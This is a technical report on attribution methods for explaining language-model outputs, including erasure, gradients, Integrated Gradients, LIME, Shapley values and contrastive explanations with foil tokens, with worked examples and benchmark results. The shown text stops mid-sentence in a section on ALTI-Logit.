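# Informative explanations of generated text: attribution methods for language models

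## How attribution explains the words a model generates

An attribution explanation gives each part of a language model's input a score for its influence on a chosen part of the output. If a model summarises a news article in one line, the explanation scores every word of the article, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlighting. The full set of scores for one output is called an attribution map. People use these maps to look for errors and biases in a model and to judge how far to rely on a particular answer.

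Researchers built most of the underlying methods for classifiers, models that assign one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A model that generates text instead selects a long series of items, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each selection affects the ones after it.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first splits the prompt (the text given to the model, including any document or question) into tokens. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

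$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues with "barking". If the vocabulary held only "barking", "crying" and "walking", with invented logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

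A decoding rule then settles which token comes next. It may take the most probable one, or draw at random according to the probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the model computes a fresh set of logits for the position after it. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_M)$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{M} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If "barking" has probability 0.84 and a question mark after it has probability 0.9, the two together have probability of about 0.76. The generated prefix is the words the model has already produced when it chooses the next one.

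Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that when tokens are drawn at random, a different random seed can produce a different token, and with it a different explanation. An attribution map explains the score the model gave to a particular token, but not the random draw that selected it.

### What an attribution score is

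*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard formal definition of attribution. A network is a function $F$ that takes $n$ inputs and returns one number. An attribution of $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$, is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$. The definition includes a baseline because calling something a cause implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. The usual baseline for image models is a black picture, and for text it can be a row of zeros in place of each word's embedding. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model.

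In a language model, $F$ is usually the logit or the probability of the token being explained. An input word has a positive score if it raised $F$ and a negative score if it lowered it, though some methods report only the size of the effect.

In this report, "attribution" always means influence, but the word has a second meaning in the same field. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the support that a source document gives to a generated statement. A source P supports a statement s if a reader would agree to "According to P, s". For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. But the model may have produced "25" from what it learned in training, without using the passage at all. The passage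 would then support the answer without having influenced it.

### Four ways to compute the scores

The most direct method is erasure: take a word out and see what happens. With $q(y \mid x)$ for the model's score for token $y$, and $x_{\neg i}$ for the input with token $i$ blanked out, the erasure score is

$$S_E(x_i) = q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x_{\neg i})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Words such as "greatest" and "worst" scored as important, as one would hope. The negative scores were perhaps more useful, because they identified words that misled the model. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scored −0.82, which means that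 removing the word made the correct label more likely.

The survey *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes two drawbacks of erasure. It needs $N$ extra runs of the model for a prompt of $N$ words, and it treats words as if they acted independently. If a prompt contains both "dog" and "puppy", blanking out either one may change little because the other remains, so both can look unimportant.

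Gradient times input is a cheap approximation to erasure. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} q(y \mid x)$ records how fast the score would change if the numbers in token $i$'s embedding moved slightly. Multiplying it by the embedding itself gives a rough estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank all the way to zero:

$$S_{GI}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} q(y \mid x) \cdot x_i$$

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's attribution score is its coefficient times its value, and this score is exact. For a language model, one forward and one backward pass give the score of every input token for a given output token.

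Deep networks are not linear, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

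Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, whereas the plain gradient takes one, and the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

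The fourth family fits a simpler stand-in, a surrogate, to the model's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME. For text, the program makes many copies of the input with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula

$$\hat{f}(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

in which $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights $w_i$ are the scores. Since they depend on which copies the program happened to draw, the sampling itself adds uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses.

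Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share costs among participants, are usually grouped with LIME. The method starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and records how much the output moves at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order, and an input's Shapley value is the average movement it causes. This deals with the dog-and-puppy problem, because in some orders "dog" is switched before "puppy" and gets the credit. Even 20 words have more than a million combinations of present and absent, so an exact calculation is infeasible for long texts and practical versions rely on samples.

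The methods can disagree even on a simple function. Let the output be the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues work out the scores for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, and the other methods' scores follow from their definitions.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
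|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME (all four present/absent combinations, equally weighted) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

None of these answers is a mistake, because removing either input brings the output to zero, and only $x_1$ limits the output. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own answer to the Shapley answer is "somewhat subjective". Readers of an attribution map should therefore know which method produced it.

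Some tools also display attention weights as scores. These weights are the proportions in which a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, mixes information from different tokens at each layer.

### From a list of scores to a matrix

For a classifier, any of these methods produces one score per input word for the single predicted label. Generating text takes a sequence of predictions, so each generated token is usually treated as a separate classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels, and the attribution method is run again at every step. The result is a matrix $A_{ij}$, where $i$ runs over the inputs and $j$ over the generated tokens. Each column is the explanation of one generated token. The number of rows grows with each step, because every generated token becomes an input for the tokens after it.

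*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library of the same name that computes such matrices. After the model generates a text, the library applies the user's chosen attribution method to each token in turn. Users can also supply a text and examine how the model would have arrived at it. The library is still under development, and Gitpedia lists version 0.7.0, from February 2026, as the latest release.

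One of their examples is a mistranslation by the model M2M-100, which turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", where *leraar* is a male teacher and *zijn* means "his". The scores below, for the first four Dutch words, come from a version of gradient times input. The top five rows are the English words, and the bottom three are Dutch words the model had already written.

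| Input | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| teacher | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| loses | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| her | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| job | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| De | | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| leraar | | | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| verliest | | | | 0.18 |

The triangle at the lower left is blank because a word cannot influence words that came before it. The column for *zijn* shows how much each earlier word contributed to the wrong pronoun. The English "her" has the highest score, 0.21, so the error is not simply a failure to use that word. But the English "teacher" scores only 0.03, while the Dutch *leraar*, which the model had generated two steps earlier, scores 0.13. Sarti and colleagues suspect a general bias towards masculine forms. When they replaced *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht*, the probability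 of the correct pronoun, *haar*, rose by 0.20. This result is better evidence than the scores alone because it shows the effect of changing the model's input.

A tidy table like this one hides a fair amount of processing. Gradient methods return a score for every number in every embedding. In the tutorial for Inseq, a short English sentence of 13 tokens and its French translation of 12 produce a block of 13 × 12 × 512 scores, nearly 80,000 of them. By default the library reduces each group of 512 to its overall length as a vector (the L2 norm), which loses the sign, and then rescales every column to sum to one. A score of 0.21 therefore means a share of the influence on one generated token, and gives no idea of how strong that influence was in absolute terms. (The columns above fall short of one, presumably because the published table leaves out special tokens.)

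Scores for word pieces also need merging, because a tokenizer may split "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation" when a reader wants one score for the word. Inseq can combine the pieces' scores by sum, average or maximum, among other rules. For scores of 0.1 and 0.3, these give 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so the choice of rule can change which word looks most important. Only the sum preserves the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

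Users can merge scores further, from words to sentences, or across columns to get one score per prompt word for a whole response, but each merge loses detail. Wu and colleagues show a map for a question about who was president of France in 1250. The model's answer starts by denying that there was one, and this part draws mainly on "Who" and "president", while the closing "in 1250" draws on the date in the prompt. A single list of scores for the whole response would hide this difference.

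### Terms for judging an explanation

Sarti and colleagues warn against using their library's output in high-risk or user-facing settings, because researchers still dispute how reliable attribution methods are. The dispute depends on a few easily confused terms.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect the evidence to be. An explanation can have one without the other. Someone who knows Dutch would expect "her" alone to settle the pronoun in the example above, so a high score for *leraar* looks implausible, but it may faithfully reflect how the model went wrong. A map that highlights only the words a person would have picked can also be unfaithful.

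Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. To measure it, Yin and Neubig showed people an input to GPT-2, two candidates for the next word and an explanation, and asked which candidate the model was more likely to have produced.

The deletion test is a common check on faithfulness that needs no human judges. It removes the highest-scored inputs and measures how far the score of the original output falls. Suppose a model gives "barking" a probability of 0.60 after "Can you stop the dog from". One explanation ranks "dog" highest, and removing "dog" lowers the probability to 0.15. Another ranks "you" highest, and removing "you" lowers it only to 0.58. The first explanation does better on the test because its deletion lowers the probability by 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the second. However, part of the larger fall may occur because "Can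 you stop the from" is ungrammatical.

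## What makes such an explanation informative

People usually consult an attribution map with a particular question in mind. An editor who finds a wrong date in a machine-written summary wants to know where the date came from. A developer whose translation model writes "his" where it should write "her" wants to know what to change. An explanation is informative if it answers the reader's question and shows why the model produced this word rather than another. It also has to describe the model accurately and be short enough to take in, and it should help the reader predict the model's later outputs.

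An explanation can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives an example of an attribution map that is faithful but useless. A developer finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution method on the token where it appears. The map assigns most of the influence to the words of the summary just before that token, and little to the source document. The map is correct, because those words did make the token likely. But the developer wanted to know which part of the document led to the error, and the map doesn't show that. A developer who concludes that the document played no part will probably fix the wrong thing.

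A map can also be plausible yet false. Yin and Neubig's test sentences include "Many teenagers were helping themselves". They count "teenagers" as the evidence for the plural pronoun, so a map does well on their test if it ranks that word high. But "Many" also signals a plural. Suppose a model had learned to rely on "Many" alone, and would no longer prefer "themselves" to "herself" if "The" replaced "Many". The test would then give a perfect score to a map that wrongly highlighted "teenagers" and a low score to one that correctly highlighted "Many".

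There is no agreed measure of informativeness. The deletion test concerns whether an explanation is true, while simulatability concerns whether it helps predict what the model will do, and there is no accepted way to weigh the two against each other. Amara and colleagues list 17 open problems in explaining generated text, including how to tell whether two explanations are similar. In 2024 they knew of no comprehensive set of test sentences for comparing methods. Nguyen argues that no single generic standard could work, because maps used to answer different questions need different tests.

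### Why this rather than that

The idea that a good explanation involves a comparison comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. On this view, understanding an event is "simply more knowledge" of how it came about.

Every event has many causes. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* notes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Similarly, a drought may explain why a famine in India came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both are causes, but which one explains the famine depends on the comparison the asker has in mind. In such a comparison, philosophers call the event that did not happen the foil.

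Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Lipton's example is the philosopher David Lewis, who visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford. If only Monash had invited him, the invitation explains his choice. If both had invited him, the Monash invitation would still be a cause of his visit, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lewis had proposed a looser rule, which requires only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lipton objects that this rule accepts the Monash invitation as an explanation even if Oxford had also invited him.

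If the word "dog" raises the scores of "barking" and "growling" equally, it is a cause of the output "barking" but does not explain why the model produced "barking" rather than "growling".

A fuller explanation is not necessarily more useful to the reader. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete scientific explanation. He says this "may not be much help", because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them might just stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

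In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences for computer scientists. He complained that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Two of his main findings are that people want explanations to be contrastive and expect the explainer to select the relevant causes.

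Miller illustrates contrast with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the foil, or the alternative being considered, is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Experiments also support the role of contrast in explanation. In a study Miller describes, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining picked out the features that set one category apart from another.

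Selection matters because even simple events have long causal histories. One short story about a fatal car accident, which psychologists have used in experiments, contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people explaining the accident mention only a few of them. They also tend to pick unusual causes. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the Challenger space shuttle than oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen was also a cause, but it is present at every launch.

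Miller therefore separates causal attribution, which extracts causes and displays them, from causal explanation. A person may be able to build an explanation from the display, but Miller does not think it reasonable to expect this of a lay user. By that standard, an attribution map is only material for an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, where researchers must still put the highest-scored pieces of text into sentences before people can use them.

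### What is wrong with the ordinary map

Yin and Neubig report that methods such as gradient times input usually give the highest score to the token just before the output. In the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", that token is "from". The high score is justified, because "from" calls for a form like "barking" and rules out "bark" and "barked". But "from" fits "crying" and "walking" equally well, so the score shows only that the model follows English grammar, not why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking".

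To produce one token, a model has to get several things right at once, including the part of speech, the tense, whether a noun is singular or plural, and the meaning. Each of these may depend on different input words, but the ordinary map adds all the evidence together. Because it uses the same colour scale for every word, readers cannot tell that "from" affected the grammar and "dog" affected the meaning.

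The softmax formula makes the mixing explicit. If the map explains the log-probability of token $v$, the gradient behind it is

$$\nabla \log p(v \mid x) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x)\, \nabla (z_v - z_w)$$

The right-hand side is an average of comparisons between $v$ and every token $w$ in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. With the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "barking", "crying" and "walking", the comparison with "crying" has 2.7 times the weight of the one with "walking", and the map shows only their weighted sum. With a real vocabulary, each score combines tens of thousands of comparisons.

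Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the comparisons, but then a word in the prompt can get a positive score without affecting the choice. For example, if a word raises all three logits by 1, it gets a positive score for "barking" even though the probabilities do not change.

A classifier with two labels mostly avoids this ambiguity. Whatever makes "positive" more probable makes "negative" less probable by the same amount, so "why positive?" already means "why not negative?" The ambiguity returns with even a few more options. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) point out in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* that highlighted text leaves the foil undetermined. Their example is the multiple-choice question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", with the answer "the drawer". The words "not in use" rule out "on the bed", and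 "clean" rules out "in the laundry hamper". Highlighting both would be correct, but it would not show the reader which one excluded which answer.

Then there is the sheer number of scores. Take a prompt of 200 tokens, about a long paragraph, and an answer of 100 tokens. Each answer token gets a score from every prompt token, which makes

$$200 \times 100 = 20{,}000$$

scores. Each answer token after the first also gets a score from every answer token before it:

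$$0 + 1 + 2 + \cdots + 99 = \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

The total is 24,950, which would take a reader almost seven hours at one second each. Naming a foil does not shorten the list, and showing maps for ten foils per token would make it ten times as long.

Many of these scores are for words that nobody would ask about. Amara and colleagues note that function words such as "a" often have no strong tie to any particular earlier word, so there may be little to explain. Other scores split up phrases such as "not in use", which gets three scores although no single word carries the meaning. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object to scoring word by word in *CafGa* for this reason, and because it wastes computation on long texts. Their tool lets users choose the segments. If the 200-token prompt had ten sentences and the answer had five, there would be only 50 scores between prompt and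 answer sentences, and 10 between sentences within the answer.

But a shorter explanation can tell people too little. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and in how many of the causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, but took more effort than people thought worthwhile. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for clarification more often when given them. A map cut down to its three highest-scored words is at best correct but incomplete. The researchers recommended explanations that are sound and complete and do not overwhelm the reader, though Miller observes that the last aim conflicts with the other two. The study tested a music recommender, so it does not settle how many words to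 show for a language model, but it is a reason to doubt that fewer is always better.

### Does contrast only suit the reader?

One objection is that a contrastive explanation might fit the way people think, as described above, but misdescribe the model. A language model computes the logits for its whole vocabulary together, and no step in the calculation has to correspond to weighing "barking" against "crying".

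Psychological research gives this worry some support, because it shows that people can prefer an explanation for reasons other than its truth. Miller reports experiments by Lombrozo in which participants had to explain a patient's symptoms. They favoured a single disease over several separate ones, even in some cases where the figures they were given made the separate diseases more likely. Miller allows that a convincing explanation might sometimes serve better than the most likely one when the aim is to win a person's trust, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to find errors in a model.

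However, naming a foil changes the question and leaves the standard of truth where it was. Asking why the famine struck this year rather than last does not make the drought any more or less real. The same holds for a model, since the difference between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities exactly:

$$\frac{p(\text{barking} \mid x)}{p(\text{crying} \mid x)} = e^{\,z_{\text{barking}} - z_{\text{crying}}}$$

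With the invented logits of 4 and 2, "barking" is about 7.4 times as probable as "crying". This ratio is a fact about the model, and researchers can test an explanation of it. If the explanation is that "dog" causes the preference, they can remove "dog" and see whether the ratio falls. If the difference in logits shrinks from 2 to 0.5, the ratio drops to about 1.6, which supports the explanation. If the ratio stays at 7.4, that is evidence against the explanation, however natural it sounded.

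However, the reply shows only that a contrastive explanation can be true, not that any particular one is. Gradient times input can give wrong attributions for the difference between two logits for the same reason that it can for a single logit.

The case for contrast also does not depend on the stronger claim that all explanations are contrastive, which philosophers dispute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts this claim and thinks that traditional theories of explanation could deal with contrasts anyway. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a view on which the two sides disagree only about language. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, hold that some questions have no foil, and that people ask these out of curiosity but ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

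This last distinction seems the most useful one for attribution. An ordinary attribution map may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's name had any influence on a generated reference letter, because the auditor is not comparing two words. But a reader puzzled by a particular word generally expected a different one, called the foil. Such readers often ask only "why this?", and Miller warns that getting the foil from them may be difficult or even infeasible, so the software may have to guess it. Lipton holds that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so the guess matters. Comparing "barking" with "Tuesday", for example, could be entirely accurate but would give the reader almost no information.

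## Explaining why one word was chosen instead of another

An attribution method explains a single number. For an ordinary map, that number is the score of the target, the token the model produced. For a contrastive map, it is the target's score minus the score of a foil, an alternative token. Yin and Neubig built contrastive versions of three existing methods and tested them on two openly available models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

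### The contrastive formulas

Erasure is the easiest to follow. With $y_t$ for the target and $y_f$ for the foil, the contrastive score of an input token is the drop in the target's score when that token goes blank, minus the drop in the foil's score:

$$S_E^*(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

If blanking out a word lowers the logit of "barking" by 2 and the logit of "crying" by 0.5, the word scores 1.5. A negative score would mean that the word made "crying" more likely relative to "barking".

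The gradient methods start from the gradient of the difference:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

Contrastive gradient times input multiplies this by the token's embedding:

$$S_{GI}^*(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

Contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the numbers in the gradient:

$$S_{GN}^*(x_i) = \lVert g^*(x_i) \rVert_1$$

It measures how strongly a token affects the choice, but it gives no sign to show which side the token favours.

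For erasure and gradient times input, a user can compute one ordinary map for the target and one for the foil, and subtract. This doesn't work for gradient norm, where the subtraction has to come before the norm is taken. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the gradients at some token were (2, 1) for "barking" and (1, 2) for "crying". Both have an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the finished scores gives zero, which hides the token's effect on the choice. The gradient of the difference is (1, −1), which has a norm of 2 and shows that effect.

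One of Yin and Neubig's translation examples shows what a foil can add. A model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French has written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and continues with "votre", the formal word for "your". The ordinary map highlights only English words, which can't explain the formality because English uses "your" in both formal and informal speech. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the map also highlights the formal French words "Vous" and "pouvez".

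### What the subtraction removes

When $q$ is the logit, a contrastive map explains the difference between two logits, which, as shown earlier, fixes the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of the softmax formula shows why:

$$\log p(y_t \mid x) = z_t - \log \sum_w e^{z_w}$$

The sum over the vocabulary is the same for the foil, because target and foil compete for the same position after the same text. It therefore cancels in the subtraction:

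$$\log \frac{p(y_t \mid x)}{p(y_f \mid x)} = z_t - z_f$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the target against the foil. A contrastive map of the log-probabilities is therefore identical to a contrastive map of the logits. Ordinary maps lack this property, and Nguyen found that explaining the logit gives a different ranking of a prompt's words than explaining the log-probability.

The Inseq library offers the difference between two words' raw probabilities as a built-in contrastive target, but this difference can give a positive score to a prompt word that doesn't favour one over the other. Suppose a word in the prompt raises the probability of "barking" from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of "crying" from 0.1 to 0.2. The gap between them doubles, so the prompt word gets a positive score, even though "barking" is twice as probable as "crying" both before and after.

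The second derivation concerns the ordinary map. Differentiating the formula for the log-probability gives

$$\nabla \log p(y_t \mid x) = \nabla z_t - \sum_w p(w \mid x)\, \nabla z_w$$

Nguyen describes the second term as a probability-weighted average over all tokens. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $\nabla z_t$ equals $\sum_w p(w \mid x)\, \nabla z_t$, and the two terms combine:

$$\nabla \log p(y_t \mid x) = \sum_w p(w \mid x)\, \nabla (z_t - z_w)$$

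In the earlier formula for how an ordinary map mixes many comparisons, the target's comparison with itself is zero, so the weights on the other tokens add up to $1 - p(y_t \mid x)$. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.99, these weights add up to only 0.01 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. A contrastive gradient doesn't have this factor, so it can stay large even when the model is almost certain.

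The "barking" example illustrates both results. The numbers below are invented and replace the logits used earlier. They show each word's contribution to three logits, assuming that contributions add up and that the other words in the prompt contribute nothing.

| Word in the prompt | barking | crying | walking | barking − crying | barking − walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
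| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| from | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The ordinary map of the "barking" logit ranks "from" highest. Subtraction removes "from" because it contributes equally to "barking", "crying" and "walking". That leaves "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking". Yin and Neubig found this pattern in GPT-2, where "dog" raised "barking" relative to a verb less typical of dogs, and "stop" raised it relative to a verb without negative connotations.

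The totals also give the odds of "barking" over "crying", which are $e^{1.8}$, or about 6 to 1. "Dog" contributes a factor of $e^{1.7}$, about 5.5, to these odds, and "stop" contributes a factor of about 1.1.

An ordinary map of the log-probability averages the last two columns. If these were the only three words in the vocabulary, their probabilities would be 0.65, 0.11 and 0.24, and the scores would be

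$$\text{dog: } 0.11 \times 1.7 + 0.24 \times 0.1 \approx 0.21$$

$$\text{stop: } 0.11 \times 0.1 + 0.24 \times 0.9 \approx 0.23$$

The two words look about equally important, although each matters for a different comparison. In a real vocabulary, "bark" and "barked" would also be foils, and "from" would get a score for ruling them out.

A word can score zero in a contrastive map and still have a large effect on what the model writes. "From" is one such word, but a reader who saw only the last two columns might think the model had ignored it.

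### A test on grammatical pairs

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive maps highlight sensible evidence by using sentences in which the right evidence is known in advance. They took the sentences from BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" becomes unacceptable if "herself" is replaced with "himself". The grammatical word is the target and the ungrammatical one is the foil.

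They used five grammatical phenomena:

- pronouns that must match the person they refer to
- verbs that require a living subject
- determiners such as "this" and "those" that must match their noun
- words such as "ever" that need a negative context
- verbs that must match their subject

They count 12 types of sentence pair, or paradigms, across the five, though their tables list 11. For each type, a parsing program identifies the word that determines which option is grammatical, such as "Katherine" for "herself".

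Three measures then compare each map with this known evidence. The dot product adds the scores of the evidence words. "Probes needed" counts how many other words a reader would check before reaching the evidence, starting from the highest score. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the evidence's rank. If the evidence ranks first in one sentence and fourth in another, the MRR is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. Random scores provide a baseline, which can be high because many sentences are short.

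Averaged over the sentence types, contrastive maps generally matched the evidence better than ordinary ones for both models and across the three measures, but the gains were uneven. The table shows the MRR of gradient times input on GPT-2 for five of the sentence types, with the average distance in tokens from the evidence to the target.

| Example (target / foil) | Evidence | Distance | Ordinary | Contrastive | Random |
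|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help herself / himself | Katherine | 2.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | sketch | 3.9 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Tracy praises those lucky guys / guy | those | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Jeffrey hasn't / haven't criticized Donald | Jeffrey | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | this | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

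Yin and Neubig found that, for most methods, contrast helped more the further the evidence was from the target. They conclude that contrastive maps better capture decisions that depend on distant context. But part of the pattern arises because ordinary gradient times input tends to rank the last word highest whatever the question, so it scores almost perfectly when the last word happens to be the evidence. For example, a map that always highlighted the last word would score 1.00 on "this mouse".

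Even so, the contrastive result in that row is poor. The word "this" plainly determines the choice between "mouse" and "mice", yet the contrastive map ranked it only slightly better than chance. In the same row, contrastive erasure on GPT-2 did worse than chance, with an MRR of 0.35.

The overall gain from contrast also depends on the model. When the published MRR values are averaged over all 11 sentence types, contrast raises gradient times input from 0.60 to 0.66 on GPT-2, where random scores average 0.57. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input averages 0.57, no better than random scores, but contrast raises erasure from 0.61 to 0.73.

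All these figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the expected evidence is sometimes doubtful. In "Even these trucks have often slowed", the foil for "often" is "ever", and the test counts "Even" as the evidence. But the absence of a word like "not" is what rules out "ever", and an attribution map can't highlight a missing word. Yin and Neubig's simulatability study tests more directly whether contrastive maps are useful.

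### Which foils call for the same evidence

If "she" and "her" are both wrong after a sentence about a man, the same words in the prompt should rule them out. Yin and Neubig used this idea to look for groups of foils that GPT-2 handles alike. They took the 10 most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils. For each target, they drew 500 sentences from Wikipedia text and computed a contrastive map for every foil in every sentence. They then joined each foil's 500 maps into one list of numbers and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group foils with similar lists.

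With "he" as the target, one group of foils contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". With "page", one group consisted of plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". The groups don't simply reproduce similarity of meaning, since the nearest neighbours of "she" in GPT-2's embeddings include "he" and "they", and those of "tabs" include the singular "tab". So the same evidence rules out the foils in a group, even when the words have little else in common.

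For the target "black", one group of alternatives contained colours and another contained nationalities and regions, such as "Asian" and "English". To choose "black" over other colours, GPT-2 relied on words including "relativity", presumably because texts about relativity often mention black holes. The maps also suggested that when the model wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a name or pronoun of the opposite gender had often influenced it.

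Other groups are harder to interpret, such as one for "five" that consists mostly of very common words like "the", "to", "a" and "in". Yin and Neubig illustrate their case with selected groups and don't report how many groups had a clear linguistic meaning, so the clusters are more useful as a source of hypotheses about GPT-2 than as proof of how it makes these choices.

### Splitting the logit difference layer by layer

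Gradient methods treat the model as one large function. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which instead uses the transformer's internal structure. At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. The logit of a word is a weighted sum of the final numbers, so it splits exactly into the contributions of each layer.

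The additions made by attention split further, because attention gathers information from separate positions. But by the middle of the network, the numbers at one position already contain information from several words. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates how much of each original word is present at each position and shares out the credit accordingly. In the paper's example, the second position adds 10 to a word's logit and the third adds 4. The input word "upon" makes up half of what is stored at the second position and a quarter at the third, so it gets

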